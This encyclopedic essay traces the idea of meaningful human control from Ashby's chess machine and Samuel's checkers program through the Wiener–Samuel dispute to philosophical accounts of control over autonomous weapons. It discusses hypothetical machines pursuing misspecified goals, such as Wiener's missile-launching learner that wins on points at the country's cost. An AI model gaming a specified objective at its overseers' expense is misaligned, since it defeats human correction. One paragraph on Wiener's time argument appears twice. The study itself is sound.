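# Meaningful human control over machines that outperform their designers

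## How a program comes to play better than its author

Meaningful human control is the kind of control people need over an autonomous system if they are to be responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from debates about weapons that select targets without a human operator. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to other machines, including self-driving cars and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Control here means the ability to bring a system into whichever of its possible states one wants, and to correct it when it departs from that state.

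A machine is harder to correct when it is better at its task than the people who made it. Someone who writes a weak chess program can look at its moves and see which ones are bad. Once the program plays better than he does, a move that looks bad to him may be one he doesn't understand. Board games are the oldest example of this problem and one of the best documented. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that his checkers program had learned to play better than he could. He and the mathematician Norbert Wiener soon disagreed in print over whether Samuel still controlled it. The question of how a machine could surpass its maker was first raised a few years earlier, about chess.

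### Ashby's question

In 1952 W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), published a paper called "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" He wanted to know whether a machine could show better judgement about chess than its designer, when every rule in it seems to come from the designer. He excluded wins by brute calculation, as when a designer who can think three moves ahead loses to a machine he built to work through five.

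His answer was yes. In his argument, the designer builds a machine that can make legal moves and register whether it has won or lost, and connects it to a source of random variation, which supplies rules for choosing moves. Most of these rules will be worthless, but they aren't limited to rules the designer knows or could have thought of. The machine plays game after game, discarding the rules that go with losses and keeping the ones that go with wins. Its play improves without further advice from the designer, who may never find out why the surviving rules work. Roger Conant, who edited Ashby's papers in 1981, drew the wider conclusion in his introduction to the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* that the true designer of such a machine is the person who built it together with the environment that sends it information.

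Ashby presented the chess player at the 1952 Macy conference, one of a series of meetings on cybernetics in the United States. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener, objected that randomness adds no information. The objection is a good one, because a table of random numbers contains nothing about chess, and a machine that only consulted the table would play nonsense.

Ashby gave his fullest published answer in a 1956 essay on amplifying intelligence. He accepted that a long enough random sequence contains every answer, but wrote that it therefore singles out none of them. A child who doodles will eventually write down a true equation, along with many false ones, and learning mathematics teaches the child to leave out the false ones. So the random source only has to supply candidates. The information comes from selection, when the results of play mark some candidates as good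 and others as bad.

One might still object that the designer built the selector, so the machine can select only what he made it to select. Ashby replied that a person can choose a selector without making its selections. A gardener who chooses a sieve, for example, does not pick out the stones himself. Ashby illustrated the difference in size between the two selections with a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green. Choosing one of two is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Both have selected the same plumber, but her selection is far larger than his, even though his started it. Similarly, a designer who specifies "win at chess" makes a small selection that starts a much larger one by the machine.

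By the same arithmetic, picking one rule out of N takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no signals, and a game that ends in a win or a loss supplies at most one. Finding the best of a million rules would therefore take at least twenty games, and in practice many more, because, as Ashby noted, rejections usually far outnumber acceptances. Whether the search is feasible depends on how far the parts of the problem can be judged separately. Ashby imagined a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. Trying every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, which no machine could ever finish. If each component can be judged separately, the search takes only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one a second. Ashby considered chess an awkward case, because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

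### Samuel's program

Checkers was a more tractable game, but with something like 500 billion billion positions, it was still too large for Samuel's program to play out every line to the end. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards on the assumption that its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program (a procedure called minimax). It then chose the move with the best score under that assumption.

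How well the program plays depends on how it scores positions. Samuel gave it a list of 38 features of a checkers position that people thought were relevant to winning. The program multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results to get the position's score. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book based on lectures he gave in 1962, Wiener explained the idea with three features: how many squares a player commands, how freely his pieces can move, and how many pieces he has. He suggested that the relative weights of command, mobility and pieces might be 10:3:2 or 9:4:4.

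Wiener did not work the example through, so the feature values below are invented for illustration. Suppose the program is choosing between two moves. Move A leads to a position with strong command of the board, little mobility and level pieces. Move B gives up some command, opens up the position and wins a piece.

| | Command | Mobility | Lead in pieces | Score at 10:3:2 | Score at 9:4:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
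| Move A | 5 | 2 | 0 | 50 + 6 + 0 = 56 | 45 + 8 + 0 = 53 |
| Move B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 40 + 12 + 2 = 54 | 36 + 16 + 4 = 56 |

With the first set of weights the program plays A, and with the second it plays B, though the board and the rules are the same. It plays B when twice the weight on mobility plus the weight on pieces is more than the weight on command. The first set gives 8 against 10, and the second gives 12 against 9. A small change in the weights can change the program's choice in any position where two moves have close scores.

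*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a program with fixed weights as having a rigid chess personality. An opponent who finds its weak point can keep exploiting it. A machine that learns can change its weights by going back over finished games and choosing the weighting that fits the won games better than the lost ones. Wiener pointed out that tricks which once defeated such a machine may then stop working.

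Samuel had two copies of the program, which he called Alpha and Beta, play each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights for the next game. If Alpha failed, the procedure made an arbitrary change to Alpha's weights and tried again. This procedure has both of Ashby's ingredients, but Samuel used the random changes mainly to escape dead ends and relied mostly on small, directed corrections. Because the score was a plain sum, the program could adjust each weight separately, which brings the search much nearer to Ashby's day than to his 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials.

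Samuel also tried a second kind of learning, which he called rote learning. The program stored positions along with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. When a stored position turned up again at the edge of a search, the program could use the old score and in effect search further ahead. After storing some 53,000 positions, it played like a better-than-average novice and was at its best in openings and endings. It played the middle game badly at first because it scored a quick win no higher than a slow one. Samuel fixed this by slightly lowering a position's score for each move it lay ahead of the current position, and called the result a "sense of direction".

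### What the program achieved

Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The program starts with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features. Samuel did not tell it how much each feature mattered, or even whether a feature was good or bad for the player who had it.

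This is a real case of what Ashby had described, but Samuel was no checkers expert, so the standard was low. By Wiener's account, after a day or so of preparation the program beat him fairly consistently for a considerable period, until Samuel took further instruction, practised, and could win again. Wiener thought this was no reason to belittle the program, since it did win and had learned to win, and that seems fair. But "better than its author" compared two players who were both still improving, and for a while the author could catch up. Good amateurs who played the version that learned by adjusting weights called it "tricky but beatable".

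People soon claimed more for the program than its play justified. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM presented as a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind the checkers program Chinook, reviewed the game in a book quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and had never played in the premier events. The game was a draw until his sixteenth move, when he moved the last man off his back row and allowed Samuel's program to get a king. Nine moves later the program made a similar blunder that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed it.

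The program did worse in later matches. Nealey won a six-game rematch, played by post over more than five months, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two contenders for the world championship, and lost all eight. The next year, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel described a much stronger program but conceded that it still could not outplay masters. Even so, the belief that computers had solved checkers persisted. Schaeffer recalled asking an official of Canada's main science funding body in 1992 why it had turned down his proposal for research on the game. The official asked him whether Samuel hadn't solved it thirty years before.

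### Learning from self-play alone

Samuel's program learned partly from people and from games in books. The Alpha and Beta arrangement suggested a way to do without both. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. After each roll of the dice, the network estimated the chance that each legal move would lead to a win, and the program adjusted the connections based on the results of play. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, the program played about 300,000 games against itself in a month, roughly three times as many as most backgammon masters play in a lifetime. At a World Cup event in 1992 it won 19 of 38 games against far stronger opponents than Samuel's program had beaten.

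AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned entirely from self-play. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, had started from records of human games of Go. AlphaZero started with only the rules and a network with random settings, so its first games were close to random play. For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search through possible continuations uses these estimates to choose a move, which is usually better than the network's first guess. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the moves the search chose and to the game's result. Repeated over millions of games, this process made AlphaZero stronger than the best existing programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its makers supplied no list of features, and none of them had to be good at any of the three games.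 Samuel could overtake his program again with instruction and practice, but AlphaZero's makers could not overtake theirs with any amount of practice.

They did supply the rules, and with them a test of success that the machine could apply by itself millions of times. A bounded task that comes with its own measure of success is a narrow domain. Wiener drew a similar boundary. He observed that even though there may be great doubt about how to win at checkers, there is none about whether somebody has won. He contrasted it with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Nobody can learn to win that game, because winning has no meaning in it. War and business lie between the two. Wiener thought that people could turn both into games with definite rules, and suspected that some were already doing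 it.

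## Control and dependence: the dispute between Wiener and Samuel

Wiener and Samuel agreed that Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat him, but disagreed about whether he had thereby lost control of it. In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which the journal *Science* printed the following May, Wiener argued that Samuel had. Samuel replied in *Science* that September, reusing Wiener's title and adding the words "A Refutation".

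Wiener and Samuel disagreed about a claim that was by then more than a century old, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Wiener thought the claim was false and that people who believed it would underrate the danger of machines, while Samuel thought it was plainly true.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She was cautioning against exaggerated ideas of one machine, but later readers turned her remark into a general claim about computers.

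Alan Turing called the claim Lady Lovelace's objection in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Following the physicist Douglas Hartree, he pointed out that she was describing the machine she knew, and that nothing she wrote rules out a machine that learns. He then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought that people who believe machines can't surprise us are assuming that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. But working out what follows takes effort, so someone can know every rule in a program and still not know what it will do.

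Near the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. He wrote that its teacher would often have little idea what was happening inside it, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Samuel knew somewhat more about his program than this teacher would, since he could print out and read its weights, but he hadn't chosen them.

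Turing's answer is about what a programmer knows. It doesn't settle how much control the programmer loses by not knowing the rest. A schoolteacher doesn't know what is going on in a pupil's head either, but can still set the homework and end the lesson. Wiener had to show that this kind of ignorance makes the maker of a machine lose control of it.

### Wiener's arguments

Wiener argued that machines can and do overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He was responding to what he took to be the common view that machines can't be original and must therefore always remain subject to their makers, who can interfere with them or change their policy whenever they like. He complained that this view had led people to laugh at Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener gave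 several reasons for his thesis, which need separating because they don't all support the same conclusion.

Wiener's first argument is about time. He granted that we might eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build. But understanding may take much longer than the machine takes to act, and he put no limit on the delay, which could be years or generations. By then our criticism of the machine is useless. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees. A machine can create this problem just by being faster than its maker, even if it is no more intelligent. Learning makes the problem worse, because the designer no longer effectively understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

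Wiener granted that we might eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we build. But he argued that this understanding could come years or generations after the machine acts, too late for our criticism to be of use. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees. A machine can cause this problem just by being faster than its maker, even if it isn't more intelligent. Learning makes the problem worse because the designer no longer effectively understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

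Wiener also argued that the power to stop a machine is of little use without information about when to stop it. Someone with locomotor ataxia, a disorder of the nervous system, may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about his position. Wiener thought the operator of a fast machine could be in the same situation. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he finds out too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have shut it down at any time in those months. This is probably the best argument in the article, since it applies even when the off switch works.

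Wiener also warned, largely through stories, about giving machines the wrong purpose. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 on a magic talisman. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the boy, and hands over £200 in compensation. Wiener observed that magic in such tales grants wishes literally. He concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". His most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning those games differ from what the country actually wants, the machine might follow its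 instructions perfectly and win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants his slave to be intelligent enough to help him and also wants him to obey, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that many clever Greek philosophers enslaved to less intelligent Romans must have ended up directing their masters' actions. Part of the comparison holds even though a checkers program, unlike the Greeks, has no wishes of its own. A master who can't judge his slave's advice, and does badly when he ignores it, will end up following it whatever the slave wants.

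Wiener did not think that machines had overtaken people in general. He divided the choice of a policy into levels, from tactics to strategy to deciding how much of the past a strategist should take into account. He expected the human brain to remain better at some level for a long time, though this level might keep moving upwards.

### Samuel's reply

According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, newspapers in 1960 presented Wiener as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler, with experts from IBM on the other side. Arthur Samuel's central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, opens by denying that a machine is a genie. He says a machine has no will and does not work by magic, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have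 are either ones its programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified.

Checkers shows what Samuel meant by a subsidiary intention. He wanted the program to win. Suppose that after many games it tends to keep its men on the back row. Samuel never told it to do this. It does so only because this helped it win, which it learned through a procedure he wrote. Samuel's description of how the intention arose is accurate, and Wiener had said nothing that contradicts it.

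Anyone who rejected this account, Samuel went on, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Many philosophers would refuse this choice. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats free will as an ability to control oneself, which people can have whether or not the world is deterministic. On that view, a person's actions could be as mechanical as a machine's and still be under the person's control. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies a similar idea to machines. It defines a system as having free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that has intentions, chooses among alternatives and controls what it does. Such agency can be rich or very narrow, so a program might have it to a small degree. If this is right, Samuel was too quick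 to deny outright that machines have a will. But whether people can control a machine is a separate question, because an owner may control a dog well even though it has a will of some kind, and a runaway lorry is out of control even though it has none.

Samuel's point that machines have no will of their own weakens part of Wiener's case. Wiener's story of a genie who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him does not fit a machine, and his comparison with slavery loses much of its force. But the monkey's paw and the bottle factory involve no hostile will, and the missile machine follows its rules, so in all three cases the trouble comes from what people asked for or specified.

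Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the subject as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later P. R. Masani, a mathematician editing Wiener's collected works, asked Samuel to comment on an essay from the early 1950s in which Wiener had been less worried about automation than he later became. Samuel (1981) admitted that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he found it hard to write a satisfactory review. He accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears "largely unjustified".

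In the same comments, Samuel quoted with approval a sentence from Wiener's early essay, which said that the danger of machines was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel noted that computers had become far more complex since then, but held that the conclusion was still valid. Yet this description also fits the bottle factory and the missile machine rather well. Both men could accept that machines have no will and that people can build their own mistakes into them. They still disagreed about whether the person who made a mistake can correct it once the machine is running.

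### What control requires

Dennett had defined control in his 1984 book *Elbow Room* by saying that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. The word "normal" keeps the requirement reasonable, since a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. The word "whichever" makes it fairly strong, since a driver whose car only turns left isn't controlling its direction, even when he wants to go left.

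Dependence is a much weaker relation than control. A machine depends on its maker's choices if at least two of the things he could do would leave it in different states. He controls it over a range of states only if he can find, in time, a way to bring about each state in that range. In Wiener's checkers example, a small change in the weights can change the program's move in a particular position, so the move depends on the choices of whoever sets them. But he may never have thought of that position, and if he had, he might not have known which move to want.

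Samuel's premise, that everything in the output comes from the input, establishes only dependence, which is weaker than control. If someone writes a program to print the digits of pi, everything it prints follows from what she wrote, but she can't decide what the thousandth digit will be. She could rewrite the program to print a 7 in that place, but then it might no longer be printing pi. Samuel was in a similar position. He could have made his program play any legal move he liked, or let it play as well as it could, but he could not in general do both.

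In the 2019 lecture Dennett makes the same distinction by contrasting ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes the shell to land where it does, and if he aims well it lands where he wants, but once he has fired he can do nothing about a gust of wind. The pilot of a radio-controlled plane can see it drift and bring it back. An example in *Elbow Room*, of a spacecraft that has gone out of NASA's reach, is closer to Wiener's ataxia. Sunlight reflected from the Earth still falls on the spacecraft, so a causal link remains, but without feedback the engineers have no control.

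Samuel's talk of derived intentions suggests that control passes down a chain, from the programmer to his rules and from the rules to the moves, as it sometimes does. A writer on the Alignment Forum, tsvibt (2022), calls this transmission and defines it as X controlling Z by controlling how Y controls Z. A general can control a platoon through its lieutenant if he can get the lieutenant to command it in whichever way he wants. If he only appointed the lieutenant and explained the objective, the platoon's conduct still derives from his decisions, but he may have very little say in what it does. Samuel wrote the learning procedure, which, together with the results of play, fixed the weights. He therefore influenced the moves, but whether he controlled them has to be asked separately at each link in the chain.

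In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control without mentioning a controlled thing. They say that being in control means being able to set goals that one can plausibly attain and then reliably attaining them. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling it. They point out that a farmer with a splendid harvest who can't cook will still go hungry, and conclude that command over other things matters less than getting what one needs.

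By this standard, Samuel appears to have had good control of the checkers program. He set out to make a machine that would learn to play well, and each of his defeats was evidence that he had succeeded, so it seems odd to describe this as an escape. Chin and colleagues would say that control comes at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. This explains Samuel's position better than either he or Wiener did. But defining control by achieved goals can also hide a problem. The owner of the bottle factory achieved his goal of maximum productivity until he went bankrupt. To see what went wrong, we still need to ask what he could have made the factory do, which is what Dennett's definition covers.

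### Depending without controlling

Saying that a machine depends on its maker may mean that its behavior reflects choices he made in the past. Samuel showed this kind of dependence, but it can exist without control. The clearest case is the gunner, who cannot steer a shell after firing it. Samuel could change his checkers program between games, but only because he still had access to it. If he had given a copy to a stranger and lost touch with him, every move the copy made would still have derived from Samuel's rules, but Samuel could have done nothing about those moves.

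People may also mean that the machine needs its maker's support, such as electricity, hardware and repairs, to keep running. Someone who provides these can usually withdraw them. This looks more like control and can be a source of it, but the bottle factory shows why it isn't enough. The factory ran on its owner's money for all six months, and he didn't know that he should stop paying. Even with perfect information, someone who threatens to withdraw support can choose only between leaving the machine on and turning it off. A father who pays his daughter's university fees can stop paying them, but that won't improve her thesis. Similarly, a maker can't get a chess program to play a different good move by switching it off.

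Finally, the maker may come to depend on the machine. New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) gives the example of car mechanics who now rely on diagnostic computers, and asks whether any of us will still know how to drive once cars drive themselves. The mechanic needs the computer to do his job, but the computer does not control him, because it has no goals for him and can't detect whether he ignores it. He may not control the diagnosis either, if he can no longer find the fault without help. Such reliance makes other forms of control harder to use. A garage can always unplug its diagnostic computer, but it would have to close if nobody there could work without it.

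Wiener's Greek slave depended on his master for food and legal standing, while the master depended on the slave's judgement. The master held all the formal powers of an owner, but in Wiener's telling the slave decided what happened. Similarly, a machine may be unable to survive without us while we follow its advice on everything that matters, so the common observation that it needs us settles little about who is in control.

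### Moves, aim and operation

A maker might try to control three things about a system like Samuel's: its moves, meaning the particular choices it makes; its aim, meaning what he builds or trains it to achieve; and its operation, meaning that he can start, stop, alter or withdraw it early enough to make a difference. Samuel and Wiener each wrote as if control were a single thing that the programmer either had or had lost, and each was right about part of it.

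The games support Wiener at the level of moves. Samuel could have overridden any move, so he still had the power to determine what the program played. But control includes being able to correct a system when it departs from what one wants, and Samuel wanted good moves. Once the program was the better player, he could no longer reliably tell which of its moves needed correcting. The subsidiary intentions don't help him, since knowing that a move derives from his wish to win doesn't tell him whether the move is good. The loss was reversible in this case. When Samuel took instruction and began to win again, he presumably recovered some of this ability.

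Samuel always controlled the program's aim. It played checkers to win from its first game to its last because he had built it to. He could also see when the aim needed adjusting and adjust it. When the program was slow to win from winning positions, for example, he made it prefer quicker wins. He could also have had it play to lose, by telling it to choose the moves it scored lowest. At this level, Samuel's remark about the programmer's intentions is more than a claim about where the program came from, because he could have given it other aims and it would have pursued them.

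Wiener's defence is that the aim is easy to specify in checkers, because the rules define exactly what winning is and nobody has a stake in the game that the rules leave out. In the missile example the designer also chooses the aim, but through the rules of a war game, which leave out things the country cares about. The machine will pursue whatever he specifies, but he has trouble specifying what he wants and may not discover the mistake while he can still change the rules. The argument doesn't depend on the machine being cleverer than its designer, and a dull but powerful machine would do just as much harm. A superior machine is likely to make matters worse, because it will be better at finding ways to score points that the designer never considered.

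Samuel also kept control of operation, and for a similar reason. He could stop the computer between moves, study the position for a week and carry on, and if the program played badly, he lost only a game. Wiener's arguments about speed and information describe what happens when there is less time and more at stake. Chin and colleagues divide control into a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and Wiener's examples fail at different steps. The driver senses the wall but intervenes too slowly, while the factory owner could have intervened at any time but had not sensed that anything was wrong.

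The checkers program's defeat of its maker supports less of Wiener's case than he suggested. It shows that a maker can lose control of the moves. To conclude that the machine is dangerous, Wiener has to add that it acts too quickly for us, that we can't see what it is doing, or that we have given it the wrong purpose. He argued for each of these, but none of his evidence came from checkers. Samuel could reasonably have asked for such evidence, but he argued instead that the machine had no will, which Wiener did not need to deny.

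### Predicting the win without the moves

Samuel could have argued that even if a programmer can't foresee a strong program's moves, he can foresee that it will win, and perhaps that is the only foresight he needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, developed this idea under the name Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge had tried to write a story about a person with greatly amplified intelligence, but his editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

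Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they could not predict every move, but they knew it would steer the game towards positions it rated as winning. As such a program gets stronger, we become more confident about the result of the game even though its next move becomes harder to predict.

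You can be confident that a player will win without being able to predict its moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On every turn, you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You can't derive this expectation from your beliefs about single moves, because you can't calculate where all the possible sequences of moves would lead. You expect Deep Blue to win because you know something about how it chooses, even though you can't predict the moves it will make along the way.

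A strange move should also change your expectations in opposite directions, depending on which player makes it. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought Deep Blue was unlikely to choose, you expect to beat it sooner. If Deep Blue makes such a move, you should expect to do worse than you had thought, because it has probably found something you missed. This matters for control of moves. Suppose a strong program makes 100 moves that look wrong to its maker, and 90 of them are better than the ones he would have played (the numbers are invented). If he overrides all 100, he fixes 10 mistakes and introduces 90. He would do better to leave the program alone, even though he knows it sometimes blunders.

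Samuel can therefore reasonably concede that he doesn't control the machine's moves and still say that he controls the outcome by setting its aim. But his control must come from choosing the aim, not from predicting the outcome. Kasparov's supporters could have become as certain as IBM's engineers that Deep Blue would win without gaining any control over the result. The engineers had control because they had chosen what the machine would try to do and could choose again. Prediction is useful to someone who already has that power, because he can then know what he will get if he uses it.

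He only partly knows what he will get, though. Arbital notes that surprising play may be impossible in a very simple and closed domain, where people already know the best moves. Noughts and crosses is such a game. A chess program's moves are surprising, but the programmers lose little by not foreseeing them, because only the result matters and the moves can't affect anything except the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do in the game, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board.

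Wiener had worried about cases without this last assurance. He wrote that a designer who no longer understands the steps of his machine's reasoning may not foresee, in time to prevent them, harmful consequences that lie outside the strategy of the game. A general with a superhuman war machine might predict with great confidence that it will win on points without knowing which cities it will give up to do so.

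## Philosophical accounts of meaningful human control

Half a century after Wiener wrote about machines that decide when to launch missiles, governments and campaigners began to argue about weapons that select their own targets. Many agreed that people should keep control of such weapons but disagreed about what this required. Philosophers proposed answers, which other researchers have since applied to cars and surgical robots. The answers matter for Samuel's case because they imply that a person can control a machine without choosing, or even following, each thing it does.

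### The person who presses the button

*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and the law, is about a mismatch between two British government positions. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Two years earlier, his ministry had published a doctrine note about unmanned aircraft that search an area and report possible targets to a supervisor. The ministry thought that letting such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be legal if the system could apply the rules of war.

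The advocacy group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The people planning an attack would need to know about the target area and why the system had suggested a particular object. One of them would have to start the attack by a positive action, and all of them would be accountable for the result. The group said that setting the mission's limits beforehand was not enough. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the phrase and notes that people who borrowed it often dropped "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what humans were supposed to control.

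A person can take part in every attack and still have no real control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and has no other information. Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) draws a similar lesson from weapons already in use. It calls for tested weapons and for operators who are trained to use them, make informed, conscious decisions, and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful.

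A chess engine can have an operator like the person with the button. Suppose a company's team has trained an engine by self-play, and no one on the team can beat it or fully explain its moves. At tournaments, an operator reads each move off a screen and plays it on the board. She acts deliberately every time and could always play something else. But she would also play the engine's blunders, because she can't tell them from its best moves. The company also runs the engine on a website, where customers play against it and use it to analyse their games.

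In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave several reasons why being "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. The person may lack information or options, or may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process. She may also have a real effect on the outcome but be unable to respond sensibly because she misunderstands what the system can do. They add that criminal courts usually require knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity before they hold someone responsible, so a rule that makes officers answer for machines they couldn't understand may be both unfair and hard to enforce.

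### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a better account in the philosophy of free will, where philosophers have long asked what kind of control over our actions makes us responsible for them. Some think responsibility requires a power to escape the ordinary causes of behaviour. If so, handing a decision to a machine might leave no one responsible for it, since the machine has no such power. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, so a person could still be responsible when a machine is among those causes.

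The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, distinguished two kinds of control with the example of a driving lesson. Sally is learning to drive in a car with two sets of controls. She steers right and her instructor does nothing, but if she had tried to go any other way, he would have used his own controls to turn the car right. Sally lacks regulative control, the power to make the car go one way or another. But she does steer it, for her own reasons and without interference. Fischer and Ravizza called this guidance control and argued that it is the kind of control responsibility requires.

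By Dennett's definition, Sally doesn't control the car's direction, since she can't make it go whichever way she wants. The two definitions suit different purposes. If turning right means hitting a cyclist, whether Sally deserves blame depends on guidance control, but someone who wants to save the cyclist needs regulative control.

A person has guidance control if the process by which she decides meets two conditions. First, it must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a good range of circumstances she would recognise strong reasons to act differently, and in at least some of them she would act on those reasons. An agoraphobic may see that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but his phobia stops him. Second, the process must be her own. She must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for the effects. Someone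 who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't control how it lands, but he is still responsible for the result because he chose to rely on the coin.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, objected that someone could meet the first condition in general and still be unable to recognise the particular reason that counted against what he did. It seems wrong to blame him. The tournament operator is in the same situation. She would notice if the engine's clock had stopped or if it suggested an illegal move, so she responds to some reasons, but she can't recognise a subtle positional mistake.

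Supervising a machine is also largely a matter of letting things happen, and the power to change the outcome seems to matter more for omissions than for actions. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer describes John, who sees a child struggling in the water and decides not to help. Unknown to John, the child will drown a second later, so John could not have saved him. Fischer thinks John may be responsible for deciding not to try, but is inclined to say that he isn't responsible for failing to save the child. An operator who lets a losing move stand is more like John than like Sally, since we can hardly blame her for not playing a better move if she had no means of finding one.

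### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about how an individual makes decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to groups of people and machines, arguing that a machine can be part of the process by which people act. They proposed that both of the resulting conditions are necessary for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition adapts the idea of responsiveness to reasons. A system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software separate a person from the effects. It must also respond to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, on which you know who won Wimbledon only if you would have believed something else had the result been different.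 Someone who has unwittingly watched a recording of last year's final doesn't know who won this year, even if the same player has just won again.

We have to ask how a system would behave in different circumstances, as well as whether it gets the right results now. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It got them right by checking for snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

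The chess engine might have a similar fault. In training it played only copies of itself, and the copies may all share a weakness that another opponent could exploit. Many wins in training wouldn't reveal this, so the team should test the engine against different programs and in unusual positions. They can do so without understanding its moves, because the results show whether it still plays well. If it does, the engine tracks the facts that make a move good. Moral reasons mostly concern how people use the engine rather than which moves it chooses. For example, the company has a reason to stop customers from secretly using the engine to cheat in games against other people, and tracking requires the engine, website and staff together to respond to that reason.

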